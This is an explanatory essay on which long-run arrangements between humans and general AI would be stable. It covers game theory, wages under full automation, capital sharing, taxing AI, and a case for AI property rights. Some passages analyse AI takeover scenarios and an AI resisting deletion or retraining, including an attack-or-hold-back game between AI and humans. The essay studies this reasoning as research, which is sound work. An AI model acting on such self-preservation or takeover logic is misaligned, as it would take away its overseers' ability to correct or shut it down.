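# Merger, containment and subordination: which arrangements between humans and general AI could last

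## The arrangements and what it means for one to be stable

General AI, or AGI, is artificial intelligence able to do all the economically valuable work that people can do. If developers build it, people might merge with the machines, contain them, command them, trade with them or live under their rule. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask which of these arrangements would last. Their work is mostly theoretical, because no society has lived with AGI yet.

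Definitions of AGI differ in ways that affect which arrangements could last. The Foresight Institute's *2026 After AGI*, a workshop page, uses the term for AI that can do "essentially everything a human can do from a computer". In a world with only that kind of AI, nurses, electricians and soldiers would still do work that no machine could, and they could refuse to do it. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, about a December 2025 meeting, instead supposes machines that "can do essentially all economically important tasks". An arrangement that depends on human manual work lasts only until robots can do that work too, so the wider definition is better for the long run.

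### Five arrangements

In a merger, people and AI become parts of one agent, through brain interfaces, brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain as software) or some other deep integration. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote an essay on the idea in 2017. Under containment, people keep AI below a chosen level of capability or autonomy, by law, agreement or threat. Under subordination, which here always means AI under humans, AI is highly capable and widely used, but humans keep final authority over it. The reverse case is rule by AI, in which AI holds final authority over humans, who may live well or badly. The remaining possibility is exchange, in which humans and AI stay separate parties and both gain from trading with each other.

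Containment and subordination are easy to confuse. A brilliant AI that carries out every lawful order is subordinate but not contained, because its authority is limited while its abilities can still grow.

Subordination also relies on a distinction between labour and the values that direct it. In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that biological human labour will in the long run be wildly uncompetitive with machine labour, even if some demand remains for human priests and poets. But people could still supply the values, as parents do when they hire a security guard to protect their children. Similarly, AI systems might earn money and fight wars on behalf of people who no longer do either. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and open to many objections, but it shows that losing every job is different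 from losing all authority. Subordination is the attempt to give up the jobs while keeping authority.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve such futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), the best-known catalogue of them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two. Nine of the twelve roughly fit the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tegmark's scenario | What holds it in place |
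|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Libertarian Utopia | Property rights among humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds running as software) and superintelligences |
| Merger, for some people | Egalitarian Utopia | Abolition of property and a guaranteed income |
| Subordination | Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces |
| Rule by AI | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Zookeeper | An AI's overwhelming power, which it uses openly, in hiding, or to keep some humans like zoo animals |
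| Containment | 1984, Reversion, Gatekeeper | A surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life, or one superintelligence that blocks any other |

In Conquerors and Descendants, AI replaces humanity, violently or gracefully, and in Self-destruction, humanity dies out before anyone builds a superintelligence. None of these three scenarios leaves two parties to have an arrangement. Gatekeeper fits the table imperfectly, because an AI does the containing and the scenario could equally be classed as rule by AI. More importantly, a catalogue describes outcomes without establishing whether they would be stable. It doesn't show, for example, whether property rights would restrain a superintelligence or whether humans could keep one enslaved for a century.

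### Three tests

An arrangement is stable if it persists because no party able to change it gains by doing so, and if it recovers from small disturbances. When applying this definition to AI, it helps to split it into three tests: Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and durability.

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. For example, where everyone drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left gains nothing and risks a collision. An equilibrium can still end if everyone changes together, as happened in September 1967, when Sweden switched all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day. There can also be more than one equilibrium, since driving on the left and driving on the right both qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* points out that some games have infinitely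 many. Several arrangements between humans and AI could therefore be equilibria, and which one comes about could depend on history.

Evolutionary stability is a population's resistance to takeover by rare variants that behave differently. Picture a queue in which nobody ever objects to pushing in. The first person to push reaches the counter early, others notice, and before long there is no queue. Where bystanders send pushers to the back, the habit never catches on. John Maynard Smith and George Price gave the idea an exact form. Write F(a, b) for the payoff to someone who follows strategy a and meets someone who follows strategy b. A common strategy s withstands a rare mutant m if

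F(s, s) > F(m, s),

or if

F(s, s) = F(m, s) and F(s, m) > F(m, m).

Either the mutant does worse against the majority than the majority does against itself, or the two do equally well against the majority but the mutant does worse against mutants than the majority does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Hawk-Dove game, a contest over a resource worth V. Two Doves get V/2 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Dove backs down and gets nothing, and the Hawk takes all of V. When two Hawks fight, the winner gains V and the loser loses C, so they average (V − C)/2. Suppose V is 4 and C is 6. In a population of Doves everyone earns 2, but a lone Hawk earns 4, so Hawks spread. They never take over, because in a population of Hawks everyone earns −1 while a lone Dove earns 0. The mixture settles at two Hawks for every Dove.

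Any strategy that meets Maynard Smith and Price's conditions is also a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria don't meet those conditions. Suppose nobody in a town uses a certain free messaging app. Nobody gains by being the only one to install it, so the town is in a Nash equilibrium. But nobody loses by it either, so a few people may install it by chance. When two of them want to talk, they do better than their neighbours, and the app spreads.

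This gap is wide for AI because software is so easy to copy. Even if every government and company were content with obedient AI and saw nothing to gain from a change, a variant that users copy slightly more often will become more common among millions of AI systems, without anyone deciding that it should.

The remaining test is durability, meaning that the arrangement survives as AI becomes more capable. Suppose two flatmates agree that one cooks and the other drives them both to work. Neither has any reason to break the deal. Years later the cook gets a licence and a car, and the deal ends even though nobody cheated. Political scientists have studied the same problem by asking how an institution that enforces itself can still end. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argued that self-enforcing equilibrium alone cannot explain this. They added quasi-parameters,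 which are conditions that people take as fixed in the short run but that the institution itself slowly changes. AI capability looks like one of these. If obedient AI is profitable, its owners have the money and the motive to make it more capable, which changes the conditions under which it was obedient.

The English writer Samuel Butler described a case of this kind in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that people would come to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Humans on the whole treat their animals well because they depend on them, and machines would depend on humans to build, fuel and repair them, so Butler thought "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly". He added that this argument would lapse once machines could reproduce, because they would no longer depend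 completely on humans, and that human interests push towards this because people want machines that make machines.

In modern terms, the key variable in Butler's argument is independence, the fraction of its output that AI could produce without human help. When independence is near zero, the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium from the machines' side, because harming people would stop the machines as well. Once independence is near one, that reason for kindness is gone, and any remaining kindness would need another source. Researchers have since formally modeled the conjecture.

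### Stable and good are different things

Butler disliked the future he thought likely. He ends the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine, and adds that if they no longer can, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, because he also imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines" in the same letter. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler repeats the argument from dependence in the voice of an invented author, who complains that many people would settle for comfortable domestication and calls it "so dishonourable a future". The complaint is about disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over how society is run, which can happen with or without material loss.

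A stable outcome can also be worse for everyone than an unstable one. In the Hawk-Dove example, individuals in the lasting mixture get two-thirds of a unit on average, while the Doves who could not last got 2. Carlsmith gives the example of arms races between states, where each side would prefer smaller arsenals all round but builds up for fear of the other. Coordination is the usual remedy, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about it because all sides want the waste to stop. He worries more that competition rewards power, which is different from goodness. An agent that values growth for its own sake cannot be persuaded to grow less, because it wants nothing else in return.

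Showing that an arrangement would last does not show that it is good. Durability makes a bad arrangement worse, and in the extreme case, called lock-in, later people cannot change it. An unstable arrangement can still have value. One that broke down after sixty years would still have shaped whole lives, and might leave people better placed for whatever came next.

### Terms from bargaining and economics

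Whether a party gains by changing an arrangement depends on what it could get otherwise. The disagreement point is what each party would get if bargaining failed. A second job offer, for example, improves a worker's disagreement point. Leverage is what a party can withhold from another, or the losses it can impose on it. Train drivers have leverage over commuters even when the drivers have little savings.

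A commitment problem arises when a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Even if the promise is sincere, nobody can enforce it once the party is strong enough, and others who fear this may act early. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work. It measures how much of people's income depends on somebody needing their work, so it bears on their leverage as well as their income.

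### The post-AGI workshops

Much of the recent discussion has taken place at a series of workshops. The first, on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, met on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers were David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, according to an attendee's notes (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). They wanted to learn "which positive equilibria are stable, if any" (*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*).

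The speakers did not reach a common view. Richard Ngo proposed the bond between parent and child as a model for relations between very unequal beings. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell responded directly to MacInnes's argument with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which citizens' welfare can survive when only two states compete. Schaeffer could not tell whether MacInnes's talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

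In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He had hoped the workshop would make people see that no plan existed, and worried that it would instead suggest that experts had the problem under control. This is one organiser's judgement of a day of mostly short talks, and he also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses. His claim that nobody had yet proposed such a trajectory is weaker than a claim that none exists.

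The organisers of the second workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, stated two assumptions, that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals give weight to what is good for humans.) The second is a large assumption that sets aside the danger of AI that disobeys, and leaves the question of whether humans could keep their place even if people succeeded in controlling or aligning AI.

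One speaker there, Millidge (2026), was more hopeful. He argued in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that competition among many AI systems need not erode everything people value, because competition produced those values to begin with. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Affection helps hold such groups together, and anger at cheats protects them. On this view, a society of AIs might develop something similar for the same reasons, but only if the agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, and enough memory for reputations to form.

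Equal power is the condition that general AI puts most at risk. Millidge replies that coalitions could still restrain the strongest AI, because being more powerful than any other individual is far from being more powerful than all of them together. That may well hold among AIs, but it offers humans less protection, since a coalition has reason to include them only if they contribute something. Millidge seems to recognize this difficulty. He said, "I don't really have good answers here" about what people should do in a world of many AIs, and suggested aligning as many systems as possible and connecting human brains to them directly. He also acknowledged that the AIs might eventually fuse into a single mind, which he thought would be irreversible.

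A third workshop was scheduled for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. The question in its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, was again whether any equilibrium preserves human values that are not competitive. The listed speakers covered much of the range of arrangements. David Krueger was to speak on the mechanics of pausing AGI, which is a form of containment, Paul Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future", and Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, on bargaining. In his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier wrote that few people have offered a positive social and political vision of life with AGI, and he attempted to offer one. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that parties able to bargain at little cost can settle many conflicts by paying one another. Of the five arrangements, Krier's proposal is closest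 to exchange.

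## Wages and ownership when machines can do all work

Trade between people and AI lasts only while each side has something the other will pay for. Most people live by selling their work, and AGI would compete with them for all of it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled such an economy and concluded that people would still earn wages, on average higher than before AGI, but that those wages would shrink towards zero as a share of national income.

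### Why machines would do all the essential work

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, sorts work by whether the economy can keep growing without more of it. Work is a bottleneck if its price rises without limit when its quantity stays fixed and output grows. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, doing science and keeping order. The price of supplementary work stays within a limit under the same conditions. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples.

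The model assumes that AGI exists and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. AGI here means that for every kind of work, including physical work done by computer-run machinery, some finite amount of compute can do what a person does. For a therapist's work that amount may be enormous, though still finite, because the machine has to make up for the missing human touch.

Under these premises, machines eventually do some of the work in every bottleneck. Suppose that AI designs all the houses and people do all the plumbing. As compute expands, AI produces more designs, but the number of plumbers doesn't grow with it. Soon an extra design is worth almost nothing and an hour of plumbing is very expensive, so it becomes profitable to move some compute from design to plumbing robots. People may keep working as plumbers alongside the robots, but only supplementary work can stay wholly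 human, because its price never rises enough to justify the compute.

### What a worker is worth in compute

Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other. In a textbook economy where output is the square root of compute times labour, four times the compute makes an extra worker twice as valuable. Once AI can do every bottleneck task, the two add instead. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

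Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the compute in machines, H is the compute that would replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The step from multiplying to adding is short. If a machine needs 100 units of compute for a job, a person who does the job frees those 100 units for something else, so the economy can count that person as 100 extra units. Constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling every input doubles output, gives the rest of the formula.

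The value of compute in other uses sets the wage. Suppose that replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes 100 units of compute, and that each unit would produce 30 cents' worth of output elsewhere. The bookkeeper then earns $30 an hour. If bookkeepers asked for $40, employers would use machines, and if they asked for $20, employers would compete to hire them and use the compute where it produces more.

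An economy with 1,000 such bookkeepers and a million units of compute produces $330,000 an hour, of which the bookkeepers receive $30,000, or 9%. If compute grows tenfold, output rises to $3.03 million an hour. The bookkeepers still receive $30,000, but their share of output falls to 1%.

People who do supplementary work that has not been automated fare no better. They keep their jobs only while their wages are below the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise employers would buy the compute.

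Restrepo's proof that workers gain as a group uses a thought experiment in which a small cross-section of the workforce moves to a zone without AGI and works there exactly as before, for the wages it earned before AGI. In a competitive economy, no rearrangement can raise total output, so the rest of the economy must lose at least as much output as these workers produce in the zone. The loss equals their wages with AGI, and their output in the zone equals their old wages, so wages with AGI are at least as high as the old ones. This result holds for total wages but not for every occupation, and it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

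Pay need not stay flat, either. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, and technology multiplies the value of both compute and labour. If ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 1 in the model's notation) and compute grows by 20% a year, technology grows by 20% a year and output by 40%. The wage formula implies that production workers' pay would also rise by 20% a year. The labour share would still fall towards zero, because output grows faster than pay.

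### The labour share in numbers

In the limit, the labour share of income can be no larger than H/(Q + H), where H is human compute and Q is machine compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the upper figure, eight billion people perform 8 × 10^27 operations per second. The world's computers have a combined capacity of about 10^21, and one estimate of the long-run limit on that capacity is 10^54.

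| Compute in machines (operations per second) | Largest possible labour share if a brain equals 10^18 | If a brain equals 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo's figure for today) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10^28 | 44% | 0.8% |
| 10^30 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 10^54 | practically zero | practically zero |

The bound is not binding today, but it falls from nearly half of national income to less than 1% as compute grows from 10^28 to 10^30. Computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. Reaching 10^28 would take another 63 years at that pace, or about 40 at the faster pace since 2007.

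These figures are rough because they count infants and pensioners as workers and treat the brain's raw speed as the speed needed to imitate a person. A program might need far less or far more, depending on how efficient it is. The uncertainty matters even more for pay than for the share. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second rents for $2 an hour, matching a brain costs $20 an hour at the lower estimate, which is a modest wage, and $2,000 an hour at the upper one.

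The direction of change does not depend on these estimates. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". An arrangement that depends on AI or its owners needing human labour therefore weakens as compute grows, even while wages hold up.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Noah Smith, an economics writer, made a more hopeful case in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024). It rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour one unit of compute can run 100 drug simulations or prepare 20 tax returns, while a person can manage one simulation or two tax returns. For each tax return it prepares, the machine gives up five simulations, while the person gives up only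 half of one. If the person trades each tax return for more than half a simulation but fewer than five, both sides gain. Smith argued that compute will always be limited, so AI will always have something more valuable to do than some of the work people can do. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument in Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), where he expected that many jobs would still require humans while total leisure rises.

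Smith and Restrepo agree about the mechanism. Two tax returns are worth at most ten simulations, because the machine could run ten simulations in the time it would take to prepare the returns. This is how Restrepo defines the wage, as the value of the compute a worker saves. They disagree about specialisation. Restrepo argues that only one country has to specialise in Ricardo's own example of two countries and two goods, though many people take Ricardo to have shown that AI would keep to some tasks and leave the rest to humans. When one country is very large, it makes both goods and so sets their relative price. In the tax example, AI would run simulations and also prepare some tax returns, and the price would settle at five simulations per return. That is the highest price the person could get, and more compute does not raise it.

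Smith himself made an exception for resources that people and machines both need, above all energy. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade beats no trade, but not that wages will be enough to live on. If data centres outbid households for electricity, and solar farms outbid wheat farmers for land, the cost of basic necessities may rise above what a worker can earn. Smith thought governments could prevent this by limiting how much energy goes to AI.

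Restrepo's proof that workers gain has the same weakness, as he acknowledges. People in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, so their old wages might no longer support their old standard of living. He replies that AGI should also expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it did not, total income from everything other than compute, meaning wages and rents together, would still rise. But that rise could consist entirely of rent, which would not help a tenant. The second reply works for people who own land as well as labour, so it makes the argument about wages depend on land ownership.

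### What Restrepo's discussants dispute

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) found the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers, but today's workers start from partial automation. Many already earn more because machines do part of their job, and full automation could lower their pay. Earlier work by Thompson and David Autor found that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert tasks in an occupation. *Discussion* also questions whether employers would keep paying workers what they add to output, since the owners of AI might change the rules if they held overwhelming political power.

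Another objection, which could help workers, is that some services are valuable because a human provides them. Spectators pay to see a human body struggle through a marathon, for example, and nobody knows what an AI equivalent of the runner would be. Thompson and colleagues also point out that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards things like health care, education and entertainment, and they want goods whose value lies in other people not having them. Restrepo assumes instead that they want more of everything in the same proportions. If people always spent a tenth of national income on services that only humans could provide, the labour share could never fall below 10%, however much compute there was. Much therefore depends on whether demand for human services grows with wealth or stays small. Even if it grows, most of the customers would be owners of capital, and workers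 would depend on what those customers happened to like.

The discussants also doubt that compute will grow as the model requires. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and scarce materials such as rare earths could also limit growth. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as 22,000 times more training compute would have, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. To show how slowly some abilities improve, the discussants cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI then scored 16% and the average person 62%. Later models have done far better, which weakens this evidence. The discussants argue more convincingly that a machine may be able to do a job for decades before it does so more cheaply than a person.

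If compute is scarce, Restrepo's model predicts a fairly gentle transition, with workers gradually leaving each task as machines take it over and total wages rising throughout. If the algorithms are missing, it predicts that wages jump. People whose last remaining task is still beyond AI earn a scarcity premium, which vanishes as soon as someone automates that task. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economy changes once AI agents can coordinate with one another, and that skill at individual tasks is not enough. In a summary of the work, Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects the effects to appear in wages before employment. If so, steady employment figures would be weak evidence that human labour was keeping its value.

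### Living on capital instead

In Restrepo's limit almost all income goes to whoever owns the compute, so people could still live well if they owned it. Few do at present. Large companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon own many of the biggest data centres, and the richest tenth of American households own well over four-fifths of all shares held by households. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that American and Chinese companies own nearly all the leading models, and that poorer countries mostly have to rent advanced chips from richer ones. It also cites a White House report that AI investment added 1.3% to American GDP in the first half of 2025, which shows how quickly the stock of AI capital is growing.

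Concentrated ownership would matter more after AGI than it does now. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate as the rich accumulate capital. The standard objection is that capital and labour have been complements. When the rich build more factories, workers become scarcer relative to machines and wages rise, which limits inequality. If AI makes capital a substitute for labour, that limit disappears. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and wages are negligible. A family that spends $50,000 a year needs $500,000 to keep its wealth constant. A family with $5 million can spend the same amount and reinvest $450,000, while a family with no capital cannot start accumulating any.

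*Dos Capital*, a critical reply, points out that this forecast assumes humans will remain the main holders of capital, they will keep investing sensibly in a world beyond their mental abilities, and everyone will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale. These are assumptions about how long an arrangement between humans and AI would last, so a theory of inequality that starts from them cannot also be evidence for them.

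### Ways of sharing the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that proposals for spreading the income of an AGI economy differ mainly in how much control over capital they give people. It ranks the proposals from least control to most.

| Proposal | What people get | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | None |
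| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Only through voting for those who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines, each with a device to direct or disable it | Direct and physical |

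Trammell and Ho admit that the last row may sound cartoonish, and that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They include it because it illustrates a kind of power that shares don't provide. Workers today can strike without permission from a court or a company, and a switch on a machine would restore a similar power to people whose labour is no longer needed.

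A basic income is the easiest of these to pay, but it depends most on the goodwill of governments, which may stop needing their citizens. Trammell and Ho think that worry may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already supports many people whose labour it hardly values, notably the old. The worry also doesn't by itself mean that the state should hand out capital instead of cash, since people could use their basic income to buy shares, or choose voting shares or a family farm if they wanted more control. But many might save too little because they grew up in a world where they could always work. Widely held capital might also protect everyone from a dangerously powerful few, a benefit that no single saver has reason to pay for. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of small ones and can coordinate shareholders' votes.

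*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a basic income paid as a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. With growth of 20% a year, a payment that starts at a tenth of average income would be worth less than a fiftieth of it within ten years. The remedy is to tie the payment to total output or the capital stock, so that people receive a share of the economy.

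Shares can also be held across borders, whereas most welfare payments stay within one country. Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules while encouraging wide international shareholding and reducing the risk that a state will seize the shares. A basic income financed by American taxes would not help a Kenyan who lost their job to an American model, but a Kenyan shareholder would have a claim on the profits. The proposal still favours people and countries that can afford to buy early.

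AI companies have not settled on a plan. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as possible responses if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, though the company says it is less certain about that case than about milder ones. *Economic Policy for AGI*, by Jacobs and Imas of Google DeepMind (2026), assesses eleven economic policies on their effects on people's welfare and resilience, their feasibility, and whether they would hold up across different scenarios. It also assesses their effects on agency and democratic empowerment, which matter because people can lose power without becoming materially worse off.

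Google DeepMind's research paper of the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers twenty-four interventions and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low incomes. For example, it might pay half the gap between a person's income and $30,000, so someone earning $20,000 would receive $5,000 and someone earning nothing would receive $15,000. While jobs exist, this costs less than paying everybody and still rewards work. But if wages disappear, everyone without capital receives the same $15,000, and the scheme becomes a basic income for people who own nothing, giving them no more control over capital than a basic income does. The paper ranks the interventions using an automated evaluation by multiple agents, so the ranking rests on modelled judgements rather than trials of the policies.

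### Taxing the machines

All of these schemes except philanthropy need a source of money or assets, and most governments today depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the problem into two stages. In the first, AI displaces labour but people still account for most consumption, so governments can tax consumption without weakening the incentive to invest. In the second, AGI systems produce most of the value and also absorb a growing share of resources for their own use, and human consumption becomes too small a tax base.

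Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing AGI in that second stage like managing a fishery. A large catch now slows the stock's growth and makes later catches smaller. The best tax rate therefore depends on how strongly people prefer income now to income later. In a simple version of the model, it equals the rate at which they discount later income, commonly put at about 4% a year. The comparison also assumes that AGI, like fish, will not vote, litigate or resist. A tax on autonomous AGI works only while humans have the authority to collect it.

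For the first stage, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process and companies bill by. At 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government ten cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so Argentina would gain revenue from Argentine users even if the model ran in Texas. Profit taxes are easier to escape because a company can shift its profits or computing to places with low rates.

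Companies could still lie about the number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the reported counts against their own records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use for its type of model, an idea they take from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are still unsolved research problems, so only the audits, the most intrusive method, are available for now. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware could avoid all these checks, so Irwin and colleagues also suggest monitoring advanced chips.

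They also consider taxing computing operations directly, which may be easier to audit. They object that if engineers halve the operations needed to write a website's code, revenue from that tax halves, even though the code replaces just as much human work and the number of tokens stays the same. But their token tax is a percentage of the bill, so its revenue would also fall if competition passed the savings on to customers. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would become a heavier burden as AI gets cheaper.

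A larger gap in the proposal is its exemption for business use, which follows Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax only final consumption. A company that replaces its accountants with AI buys tokens as a business input, so it owes no tax on them. The tax might pay for a basic income, but it would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models why a government might want to slow automation. A firm that automates a job saves the whole wage but bears only a little of the loss from the worker's reduced spending, which is spread across all firms. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and profits fall along with workers' incomes. A basic income or a tax on capital income helps people who lose out but doesn't change firms' decisions to automate. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms help partly, but in this model only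 a tax on automation itself fully corrects the problem. The result depends on demand falling, which economists dispute. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 podcast interview with Imas and Trammell has a section on why a collapse in demand is unlikely. If owners spend or invest what they save on wages, total demand can hold up even while workers lose their incomes.

### Whether property would protect people

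The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether those machines obey the law. He compared this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly wants low prices and neighbours who do not steal. People who had saved before machines overtook them would be in a similar position. If machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, even a small human share of a vast economy could pay for a comfortable life.

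A society of AIs that traded with one another would need property rights, and seizing human assets might make every AI owner fear being next. Respect for human property would then be an equilibrium, with each AI upholding it because the others did. This argument depends on the same property rules covering humans and AIs, but legal systems have often treated insiders and outsiders differently. European settlers in North America enforced property law strictly among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. The takings did not bring down the settlers' own property system because everyone knew whether they were insiders or outsiders, and AIs could tell humans from AIs at least as easily.

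Hanson's case is therefore strongest where humans and AIs would be hard to separate, for example if they held shares in the same companies under the same contracts. Wide shareholding of the kind Bostrom proposes would help bring this about. Human wealth would be easier to take if it were kept in separate accounts or reserved territories.

Beren Millidge, who was hopeful about cooperation among AIs, argues that owning capital will not protect people from disempowerment. People can legally own a company without controlling it in practice. A shareholder who cannot understand the business has to rely on AI to choose investments, read the accounts and vote. Each decision to rely on AI can be sensible and make the shareholder richer, but together these decisions leave AI running the company.

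Britain's landed families show how owners can lose their position without a revolution. They entered the industrial age with great wealth and secure legal title to it. From the 1870s cheap American grain cut into their rents, and in 1894 Parliament introduced a tax on estates at death. Many of the families stayed comfortable for decades, but the country's wealth and power shifted to others.

Human owners could also grow richer while their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose that people and a group of self-owning AI firms start with equal capital and both earn 10% a year. The people spend 3% of their capital each year, and the firms reinvest everything. After fifty years the people are about thirty times richer, but their share of the total has fallen from half to a fifth. Hanson could fairly call that a prosperous retirement. Millidge worries about what happens next, when people own a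 shrinking share, no longer manage any of it, and need the rest of the economy to keep honouring their claims.

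## Bargaining and trade between humans and AI

A shareholder's claim is worth something only while those with power have a reason to honour it. One way to supply that reason is to let AIs own property and make contracts, so that they too would lose if the law broke down. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein make a detailed case for this. They defend AI rights as a way to protect humans, whether or not AIs can suffer.

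### Why conflict is the default

Under present law an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at will, with the backing of the courts and police. Suppose a company finds that its AI's goals overlap with its own by 40%, and that it could build a replacement with 80% overlap. The company has a strong reason to switch. An AI that can plan will foresee this and has a reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals once deleted. The company gets the whole benefit of shutting the AI down, but the AI may retaliate against anyone likely to side with the company.

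Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AI as a game in which each side can attack or hold back. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, because anything less invites a counterattack.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an aggressive one yields 1,000 instead of nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

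Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order rests on the assumptions that the winner gains control of what the loser would have used, that attacking works better than defending, and that a war between two attackers destroys more than a one-sided attack. If peace were worth more than a successful surprise attack, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

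Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion can't be made worse off. A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. Suppose this right raises what an AI gets when it obeys and humans exploit it to 1,500, while humans get 3,500. The AI would then prefer obedience to war, and humans would prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone.

This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. Both conditions can hold if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have only 3,999. The peace also depends on continued exploitation, since an AI that humans left alone would do better by attacking. Each improvement in the AI's treatment leaves humans worse off, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep their word. If humans expect AI to grow stronger, they also have a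 reason to strike while they can still win.

### Rights that make trade possible

Ordinary commerce has the same structure. Without courts, a party who has already received the goods or the money does best by giving nothing in return. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest sale gives each party 3, no sale gives each 1, and cheating an honest partner gives the cheat 5. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with only 2, less than from an honest sale. Companies, which are also nonhuman, can already make contracts, own property and sue almost everywhere. Salib and Goldstein would extend these rights to AIs. People might then offer an AI computing time for its own projects, and the AI might offer a cancer treatment in return.

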